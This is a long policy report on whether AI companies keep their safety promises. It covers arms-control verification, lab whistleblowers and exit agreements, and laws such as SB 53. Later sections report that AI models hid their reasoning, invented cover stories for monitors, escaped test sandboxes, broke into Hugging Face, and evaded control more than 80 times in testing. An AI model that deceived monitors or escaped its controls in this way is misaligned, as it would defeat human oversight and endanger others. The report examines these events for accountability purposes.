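New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that came into force in 2011, worked very differently. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, required both to exchange data on where their missiles were, and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile, and the hosts had to show how many warheads it carried, though they could cover the warheads to hide their design.

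Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia later refused to resume them. In January 2023 the US State Department reported that Russia was violating its duty to allow inspections. The department could no longer confirm that Russia was within the warhead limit, but did not find that Russia had exceeded it. Russia suspended its participation the following month. The treaty, which Asia Times calls the last remaining nuclear arms control agreement between the two countries, expired in February 2026.

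The refusal to admit inspectors was itself useful evidence because it visibly violated New START. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, keeping inspectors out broke no rule.

Random arms inspections would be hard to copy for AI weapons. Suppose a country hides banned missiles at 5 of its 100 bases, and inspectors visit 10 bases at random each year. They have about a 42 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the five in the first year, and about 80 per cent over three years. If the banned item is a software setting that the country can change while the inspectors are travelling, their chance of finding it is close to zero, however many bases they visit.

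Inspectors could ask to read the software, but showing an enemy how a country's weapons choose targets would also show it how to fool them. Nuclear inspectors can count warheads under covers that hide their design, but there is no equivalent for software. Even if inspectors read a genuine copy, they would still need to know that every weapon was running it.

AI is more like biology, because the same technology has peaceful and military uses and a small team can hide a great deal. But governments may have more reason to break promises about AI. Nixon's advisers doubted that biological weapons had much military use, whereas a drone that needs no radio link has an obvious advantage over one that an enemy can jam. Promises to limit the training of very large models may be easier to verify, since that training requires big data centres.

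### The case for unverified declarations

A declaration, like a company's internal rules, can help people who want to comply. Directive 3000.09 requires that trained operators have clear procedures for switching weapon functions on and off, so a military lawyer can cite it when objecting to a weapon that lacks such procedures.

Declarations also set norms that matter after a breach comes to light. The Biological Weapons Convention did not prevent the Soviet programme, but it gave Britain and the United States a strong basis for demanding that Moscow end it. A government that had promised human control would find it harder to defend an autonomous attack that went wrong.

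Governments' promises about AI may also lead to better agreements. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed at their September 2026 summit to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. If one country's drones attacked the other's ship by mistake, a working channel might prevent a war even if neither side could verify the other's account. Both governments can also test a channel by using it, which they can't do with a general promise of human control.

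The danger is that a government relaxes because it believes its rival's promise, or treats the declaration as a reason to stop negotiating. A country that would lose badly if its rival cheated should plan for that possibility.

Britain proposed the latest of these agreements on 30 November 2026. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham calls for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. It would have four "guardrails": people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong; governments and the public learn about the risks; independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks; and AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine.

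The third guardrail goes further than the declarations about military AI, none of which provides for independent checks. But it applies to developers, and the announcement includes no equivalent check on governments. Britain's AI Security Institute, which Burnham offered as an independent evaluator, is part of the British state. It can be independent of OpenAI or Google, but it could not independently verify how Britain's own armed forces or intelligence agencies use AI.

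The institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. China, Russia and the United States, all G20 members, might find it easier to agree on inspecting companies than on inspecting each other. A compact limited to companies could still reduce some serious risks. If governments added a promise to keep their own AI under human control, that promise would have the same weakness as the Shenzhen understanding unless they agreed on who could check it.

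## What have employees revealed, and what did it cost them?

When an AI company skips a safety test or ignores its own red line, employees are often the only witnesses, because the evidence is in test results, internal messages and meetings that nobody else sees. Outsiders likewise learned about the Soviet biological weapons programme, which was far more secretive than AI companies are, mainly from people who had worked on it. Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that without effective government oversight, current and former staff are among the few people who can hold these companies to account.

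### The chance that anyone speaks

Suppose 20 people know that a company has broken a promise, and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67 per cent, which leaves a 33 per cent chance that somebody reports it. The selfish firm that gains 10 from a breach and loses 50 if caught stays honest if the chance of being caught is at least 20 per cent, so 20 witnesses are enough to deter it, even at 2 per cent each.

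Small changes can sharply weaken this deterrent. If confidentiality terms and the fear of losing shares cut each person's chance of reporting from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the chance that anyone reports falls to about 10 per cent. It also falls to about 10 per cent if each person's chance stays at 2 per cent but only five people know. Companies often have good security reasons for telling fewer people, so the deterrent can weaken even when nobody intends to hide a breach.

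Loyalty lowers the chance that a breach is reported because it makes colleagues behave alike. Suppose that in nine teams out of ten nobody would report a breach, because they trust their managers or don't want to hurt their friends. In the tenth team, each of the 20 members has a 20 per cent chance of reporting. The average chance per person is still 2 per cent, but a breach in a randomly chosen team has only about a 10 per cent chance of being reported.

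### OpenAI's exit agreements

Nobody has measured these chances at a real AI company, but documents from OpenAI show how a company can lower them. OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a share in the company's value that "vests" once an employee has earned the right to keep it. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement never to criticise it if they wanted to be sure of keeping their vested equity. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper as writing that even acknowledging the agreement would violate it. So outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who made no complaints had none or had promised not to voice them.

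The clause is well documented. Under a separation letter that Vox obtained and the blogger Hasnain quoted, leavers had to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who had signed the letter, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. Sam Altman said he had not known about it. Gizmodo summarised Vox's evidence that Altman and other executives had signed documents containing such terms. The signatures make Altman's account harder to accept, but they don't prove he was lying, because people do sign documents without reading every clause.

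Altman also said OpenAI had never used its power to cancel vested equity. But even an unused threat can silence people. An employee with $2 million in vested equity who saw a 10 per cent chance of losing it would face an expected loss of $200,000 by speaking, with no financial gain. But one former employee, responding to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online attempt to find out who was still under such an agreement, recalled signing without ever imagining that OpenAI could take the equity back. Later legal advice suggested the agreement was probably unenforceable.

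Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost trust in its leaders, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. He said he wanted to remain free to criticise the company later, and estimated that refusing put at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth at risk. He still had confidentiality duties from when he joined. Because he risked so much money, his refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right about OpenAI.

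Six days after Vox's first report, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. This covered Kokotajlo. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI also dropped the clause from its exit papers and released most former staff from it. Kwon apologised for the distress it had caused. OpenAI did not release former staff from agreements in which it had also promised not to criticise them, and it repeated this exception in a July letter to senators, according to NDTV. Outsiders do not know how many people are still under such agreements.

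The documents showed one reason the public might not have heard if OpenAI had broken a promise about model safety, though they did not show that it had broken one.

Equity can still discourage criticism without such a clause. Fortune (2026) interviewed Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who was worried about vested OpenAI equity that he could not yet sell and that made up a "huge proportion" of his net worth. Ho was not a whistleblower, but anyone in his position would lose money if a scandal reduced OpenAI's value.

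### What OpenAI's staff alleged

The best-supported disclosure about a safety procedure concerns a test in India. According to Warren and Trahan (2024), two Democratic members of Congress who wrote to Altman that August, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in Bing there in 2022, before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft denied this at first, then admitted it after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and journalists asked questions. The disclosure let outsiders check an internal rule requiring the board to review powerful models before anyone deployed them, and Microsoft's admission leaves little doubt that the test broke it.

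The evidence about GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, is less conclusive. Employees told the *Washington Post* that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests to meet a launch date. In a later *Post* story carried by the Press Herald (2024), an OpenAI representative said the company had "squeezed" the testing into a week. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but said it "didn't cut corners", and told senators that it had consulted more than 100 outside experts. In 2023 it had pledged to the White House that it would test models before release, but the pledge set no minimum length for the testing, so a hurried week could satisfy the wording. The employees' account makes it likely that OpenAI rushed the tests, but not that it broke the pledge.

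On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn*. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The only current employee to sign by name worked at Google DeepMind. The signatories asked AI companies to:

- stop using agreements that ban criticism about risks, and not punish critics through their vested equity;
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
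- allow open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, if one existed. They did not describe any particular broken promise, an omission Platformer raised in its headline, *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Confidentiality agreements, which the letter complained about, would explain the lack of detail. But people with strong general worries and no specific breach to report might have written the same letter.

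The next complaint was about the agreements themselves. On 1 July one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American securities law, as ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported. The commission's rules forbid companies to stop people reporting possible violations to it. As Warren and Trahan quote the letter, it made four allegations:

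1. OpenAI's bans on criticism had no exception for reports to the SEC.
2. Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
3. Staff had to keep the agreements themselves secret.
4. Staff had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

OpenAI replied that its policy protected the right to report to any government agency and that it had already removed the terms barring criticism. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, asked for the revised agreements and for the number of times staff had sought permission to speak to federal authorities. According to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024), the SEC would not say whether it had received a complaint, so the public could not track the allegations.

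### Two accounts of a dismissal

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its superalignment team, in the spring of 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *The Information* that the company had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. They relied on one unnamed source and could not establish what the two were accused of leaking.

Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises the account Aschenbrenner gave in a podcast interview that June. He had written a memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign spies stealing model weights. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to members of the board and received a formal warning. Some months later, OpenAI fired him for sharing a planning document with outside researchers. The company said the document contained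 sensitive information, but Aschenbrenner said he had removed anything sensitive and that sharing such documents was normal. He also said OpenAI told him the memo was why it fired him rather than giving him another warning.

OpenAI did not respond to Transformer. It told the *New York Times* the following month that it appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, but that they had not led to his departure. In both accounts, he raised concerns about security and shared a document outside the company. The accounts differ on why OpenAI fired him, and the records that might settle this belong to OpenAI.

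The commitment in question was OpenAI's 2023 pledge to protect unreleased model weights, which outsiders can hardly check. The *Times* gave some independent support to Aschenbrenner's judgement that security was inadequate, reporting that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and that the company had not told the public. But the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and Aschenbrenner's judgement remains one employee's opinion. His dismissal may have affected other people's willingness to speak. William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, told Business Insider that it was one of the events behind the principles in *A Right to Warn*.

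### Meta and Google

Meta has gone further than OpenAI by enforcing an agreement against criticism. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, published the memoir *Careless People* in 2025. Meta called the book false and defamatory and obtained an emergency ruling from a private arbitrator. According to the Future of Life Institute, the ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company under an agreement she signed when she left, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Her lawyer says he cannot promote the book either. Meta said in 2025 that it had not made her pay anything.

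The arbitrator decided that Meta could probably enforce the agreement, not that the book was untrue. Wynn-Williams left in 2017 and wrote mainly about Facebook's politics and management, so the book can't be used to check any AI safety commitment. But what happened to her may discourage a Meta researcher who knows of a broken AI promise from revealing it.

A Google DeepMind engineer claims that the company unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account and denies firing anyone for their opinions. An employment tribunal can decide whether the dismissal was fair, but it has no reason to rule on whether Google kept its promises about AI.

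### The warnings of 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts. Coxon gave up all his Anthropic equity by leaving after four months, because it vests after six, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He still owns equity in OpenAI, which might have given him a reason to criticise only Anthropic, but he criticised both.

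Anthropic hardly disputed Coxon's warning. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". These replies are better evidence than the resignation, since a company has little to gain from admitting that it lacks a plan. But they concern the danger of AI development as a whole. Coxon did not allege that Anthropic had broken a particular promise, and he told Axios he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners later.

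*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, some of whom worked elsewhere. These sources alleged that the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or invented a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some sources thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

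OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. In the replies Mills reports, neither company denied that the models were hard to control. OpenAI had disclosed two escapes from its test environments earlier in the year, which makes the sources' account more plausible.

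Their disclosures are relevant to promises not to release a model until its safeguards are adequate. The companies had not broken those promises, because they had not released the models in question, and the internal debate suggests that at least some staff took the promises seriously. The fear that executives will choose profit over safeguards is a prediction. The disclosures are better evidence about whether companies kept promises to have adequate safeguards during development, but a model defeating its controls in an experiment may only mean that the company is running the right experiments.

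### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal conduct. A developer that promises a month of safety testing and does a week may have broken no law, in which case an employee who reveals it may have no protection. *A Right to Warn* made this point in 2024, when few laws dealt with the risks it described. The gap has narrowed since then.

| Rules | Whom they protect | What people can report | What they leave out |
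|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Contractors, staff in other jobs, and disclosures to the press |
| EU whistleblower directive, which covers the AI Act from August 2026 | Current and former staff, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and people who help them | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws | Broken promises that breach no EU law, and military AI, which the AI Act does not cover |
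| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill from 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law on AI, security flaws that could let someone steal AI technology, and failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Disclosures to the press, and broken promises that create no such danger |

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so a safety tester who sees a company ignore its framework can report the violation to California's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation. Illinois's SB 315 has similar provisions.

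SB 53 protects reports of danger only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An engineer outside the safety team who reports a suspected violation can usually rely on an older California law that protects any employee who reports suspected illegality. But if the engineer reports a danger that breaks no law, SB 53 gives no protection, because assessing risk is not part of the engineer's job.

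The European directive covers more people than the two American measures. Unlike them, it can protect someone who goes public, provided the authorities do not act in time or there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. An employee in San Francisco can send a report to the EU's AI Office, but a European court may not be able to reverse a dismissal in California.

Grassley introduced the federal bill with senators from both parties, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would have fit Aschenbrenner's memo better than any law in force in 2024, since the memo was about the theft of weights. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to remove these rights. It probably would not have protected him for sending a planning document to outside researchers, which OpenAI gave as its reason for firing him.

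Other laws cover some false safety claims, but they don't help when a promise was too vague to be false. A deletion pledge that deceives consumers may already be illegal, so an employee can report it. Since Anthropic became a public company in November 2026, federal law has also protected staff who report that it is misleading its shareholders.

### Companies' own policies

A company can promise its staff more protection than the law requires. The Future of Life Institute scored nine companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 items, each from 0 to 10. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. xAI scored 1.0, and the other four scored 0.5 or less. The institute gave no points where it had no information, and relied heavily on survey answers for Google and Meta, so the scores measure disclosure as well as protection.

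The four leading companies got full marks for protecting people who report violations of safety frameworks or public AI commitments. OpenAI scored 10 for acknowledging a report within a week, while Anthropic scored 0. Anthropic scored 10 for letting investigators exchange messages with someone who remains anonymous, while OpenAI, Google and Meta scored 0. Only Google got full marks for protecting responsible disclosure to the media, where Anthropic and Meta scored 0.

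Meta also scored 0 on whether it states that non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety reports, which fits its conduct towards Wynn-Williams. It told the institute that it was writing a new procedure for AI risks that would send every report to its chief AI officer, among others. This would not reassure an employee whose report is about that officer.

No company scored anything for regularly measuring how well its whistleblowing system works, for example by tracking how it resolves reports and how often retaliation follows. Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI in 2024 how many reports its anonymous "Integrity Line" for staff had received, and whether the company had punished anyone who used it. Outsiders can't verify a company's promise not to retaliate unless they can see such figures. Even then, an unused hotline may mean that staff have no concerns, or that they don't trust it.

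One promise in this area was easy to check. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic had said it would soon publish its whistleblowing policy, and the policy was public by the following summer.

### How far to believe a disclosure

As with OpenAI's pledge of computing power, the public hears mostly from people who are unhappy with the company. Some critics have a grievance, a book to sell or shares in a rival. The company also has an interest in denying their claims, and it controls most of the records.

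A disclosure deserves more weight if it is specific and backed by evidence that does not depend on the speaker's honesty. For example, Vox had OpenAI's documents, and Microsoft admitted the test in India. A claim is also more credible when several people make it, provided they did not all hear it from the same colleague. Anonymity protects sources but makes this hard to judge. Readers of Mills's report, for instance, can't tell how many of the two dozen people saw the tests themselves.

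Disbelief also weakens the deterrent. If there is a 33 per cent chance that at least one of 20 witnesses reports a breach, but the public believes such a report only half the time, the effective chance of detection is about 17 per cent, below the 20 per cent needed to keep the selfish firm honest.

Silence from employees is only weak evidence that a company kept its word. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the company broke a promise and, if it did, a 33 per cent chance that an employee would have said so. If no employee does, the chance of a breach falls only to about 40 per cent. If the company has made its staff more reluctant to speak, so that the chance of a report is 10 per cent, the chance of a breach falls only to about 47 per cent.

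Employees could supply the missing evidence by confirming that a company kept a promise, but they seldom have a reason to, and people would distrust a loyal employee who did. Confirmation from a critic is more convincing. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast competitors, which is easier to believe because it went against the main argument of his campaign, though he had been there for only four months.

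## Does the law make companies keep their own safety promises?

The law may give officials, investors or business partners a way to hold a company to a safety promise, even one it made voluntarily. A public official with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, can ask for far more than an employee who reveals a broken promise, since the employee can disclose only what they know.

| Route | Who can act | What they can obtain | What they must prove |
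|---|---|---|---|
| Laws on safety frameworks | In California and New York, the attorney general | Records; penalties | The company broke its own framework, missed a required report or made a materially misleading statement |
| Consumer protection | The FTC and state attorneys general; in many states, customers who lost money | Records and testimony; court orders, penalties or refunds | A claim was likely to mislead reasonable people about something that mattered to them |
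| Securities law | The SEC and investors | Records and testimony; fines or damages | A statement important to investors was misleading and, in most cases, the company knew this or was reckless |
| Contract | The parties | Records relevant to the lawsuit, and any inspections the contract allows; damages or performance | The contract contained the promise, and the company broke it |

### Older laws against deception

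Under consumer-protection law, officials usually don't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. The FTC used it against companies that broke deletion pledges, and states have similar powers. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT's alleged harm to users. Four of the ten counts are for deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*.

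Small penalties can add up under these laws because courts may count every misleading communication separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 a violation.

Securities law protects people who buy and sell a company's shares. If a developer's prospectus falsely states that every model passed a certain safety test, investors who bought shares in the offering can sue without proving that the company lied. In most other cases, investors have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Courts tend to dismiss claims based on vague phrases such as "we take safety seriously", because no sensible investor would rely on them.

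Fraud is also harder for investors to allege when a promise can't be checked. American courts generally require them to set out specific facts suggesting fraud before they can demand the company's internal records, but those records may be the only place to find such facts. Investors therefore often depend on a leak, an accident or an official investigation, such as one by the SEC, which can demand records on suspicion alone.

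A sincere promise that a company later abandons is not necessarily deceptive. A plaintiff trying to show that a promise to pause was fraudulent would usually need evidence that the company never meant to keep it. A claim such as "we monitor all our tests" is easier to challenge because it describes the present, and the company's own records could prove it false.

### Promises in contracts

A contract can cover promises about the future, but usually only the parties can enforce it. OpenAI's business customers could negotiate a right to inspect how it handles their data. A member of the public worried about a dangerous model has no contract to rely on.

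Sometimes the other party to a company's safety agreement is a public official. In 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, allowed OpenAI to restructure after it signed a binding agreement. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. Bonta can therefore ask whether the committee did its work. Outsiders can only urge him to act, as in a coalition's request, described by the Economic Security Project, that he examine whether OpenAI's foundation is keeping its commitments in the agreement.

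### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own published framework. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties apply to developers of these models whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million the previous year. Outsiders may not know how much computing power a model required, and state officials must consider this problem when they recommend changes to the law's definitions.

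SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. The law does not set a minimum standard for any of the ten. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using outside assessors, but the law does not require an independent audit.

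When it releases a new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how outsiders were involved. It may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security if published, but it must keep the full version for five years. The attorney general could ask for that version in a later investigation.

Developers must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage those risks, and large developers must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

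Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law defines four kinds of incident:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
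3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

SB 53 gives the state much more information than it gives the public. The public cannot use California's public-records law to obtain these reports. From January 2027, the office will publish an annual summary without company names. Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

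Only the attorney general can sue for a violation, and the maximum penalty is $1 million. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in that much about every ten minutes. If the penalty were the only consequence, it would not deter a breach worth more than $1 million to the company, even if the company were certain to be caught. But one episode may involve several violations, and a court's finding could damage the company's reputation and encourage other lawsuits.

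SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, so a classified contract could limit what California can enforce.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Much of that version, contained in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), matches SB 53, including a company's duty to follow its own framework and the definition of a critical safety incident.

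| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Main enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
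| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to test a model directly | None in the statute | None in the statute | Yes |

New York will have a new office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules on reporting and publication. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, developers will send their safety and security reports to this office instead of the attorney general. The office must also approve any change to the schedule for reporting internal risks, whereas California lets the developer choose the schedule. But legislators cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely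 with California* notes.

The European code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but the AI Act legally requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance another way.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models directly or through independent experts, and order developers to restrict or withdraw them. It could therefore check some safety claims without waiting for a whistleblower or accepting the company's summary. Testing is less useful for checking past conduct, such as whether staff followed a promised procedure last spring, because the Commission still needs honest records for that.

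The code also gives outside evaluators a larger role than the American laws do. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how an imaginary developer might follow it. The developer gives independent evaluators access to its most capable models, including versions with few safeguards, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

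The Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. The dispute was over whether those safeguards were necessary for a model with strong hacking ability but no proven long-range autonomy. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied. The company called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had clarified what it meant in the model's safety report.

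Ambiguity in the framework may help OpenAI more against a charge of making a misleading statement about its compliance than against a charge of breaking the framework. If the attorney general brought the first charge, OpenAI could invoke SB 53's good-faith exception by arguing that its reading was reasonable and that it had acted in good faith. SB 53 has no such exception for breaking the framework, so a court would have to decide what the framework required, though it could consider OpenAI's good faith when judging how severe the violation was.

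The court would then need evidence about the model. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, backed by its experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks without help. In court, the attorney general would have to prove the violation, and could ask for test results and internal discussions that outsiders have never seen.

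The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and by early December no official finding on whether OpenAI broke its promise had become public. SB 53 makes that promise a legal duty, but it doesn't let The Midas Project take the case to court itself.

### An attack that did not have to be reported

SB 53 apparently did not require OpenAI to tell the state that its models had broken into Hugging Face in July. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the reporting rule covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. No one is known to have been hurt, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion.

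The exclusion for tests is narrower than this account suggests. It applies when a developer designs a test to make a model deceive its developer and escape its controls. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had not told them to leave the closed environment. The state could therefore argue that the exclusion did not apply, but it would still have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI and that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Even a successful argument would only have led to a confidential report.

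Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered it strong and that he had worked to produce a bill the governor would sign. The governor had vetoed his previous one. The reporting rule is only one part of the law. A company whose models escape from a test may have broken its framework or misled people about its safeguards, even if it had no duty to report the escape.

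Officials used other powers to investigate. A coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California went further and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). California Attorney General Bonta sued in November.

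Bonta's case, set out in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, relies on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint's title page does not cite SB 53, although an unfair-competition claim can be based on a violation of another law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to monitor its models closely and test them in secure environments, while failing to follow its own internal policies. OpenAI's statements were mostly about what it was already doing, so a court can test them more easily than a promise about the future.

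Bonta says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, his investigation revealed something that SB 53's reporting rule had not. But he also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A company can resist a subpoena until a judge orders it to comply.

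The allegations are unproven. A trial could establish whether OpenAI's descriptions of its safeguards were true, using evidence that OpenAI did not choose. If the two sides settle first, as Amazon and Everalbum did with the federal government, the public may never find out.

### The incentive to promise less

Laws that make companies keep their own promises may encourage them to make weaker ones. Suppose a developer aims to test every model for 30 days but expects to fall short on one release in five. If it promises 30 days and makes ten releases a year, it should expect two violations a year, with penalties of up to $2 million. It can avoid them by promising 20 days, or merely "appropriate" testing. The vague promise is worse for the public because nobody can tell when the company has broken it.

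SB 53 lets a developer lower its safety standards as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days, though the framework must still cover all ten required subjects. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law basically requires companies to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

Anthropic's conduct fits this concern, at least on the surface. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, it dropped its commitment to pause and turned some of its strictest promises into recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. A company with two documents can limit the one written for regulators to what it is sure to do and keep its ambitions in the other.

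A court might not accept that separation. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and the attorney general could argue that Anthropic's main policy fits the definition too. The ban on misleading statements also applies whichever document they appear in. But Anthropic describes the safety goals in its new roadmap as "no hard commitments", so missing one probably wouldn't violate either rule.

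The timing alone does not show that the law caused the change. Anthropic said it made the change because pausing alone would let less careful competitors take the lead. Companies had also begun to loosen their promises before California passed SB 53 in September 2025. Anthropic added its broader exception for competitors' behaviour in October 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI published theirs in the first half of 2025. Competition explains these changes at least as well as fear of lawsuits does.

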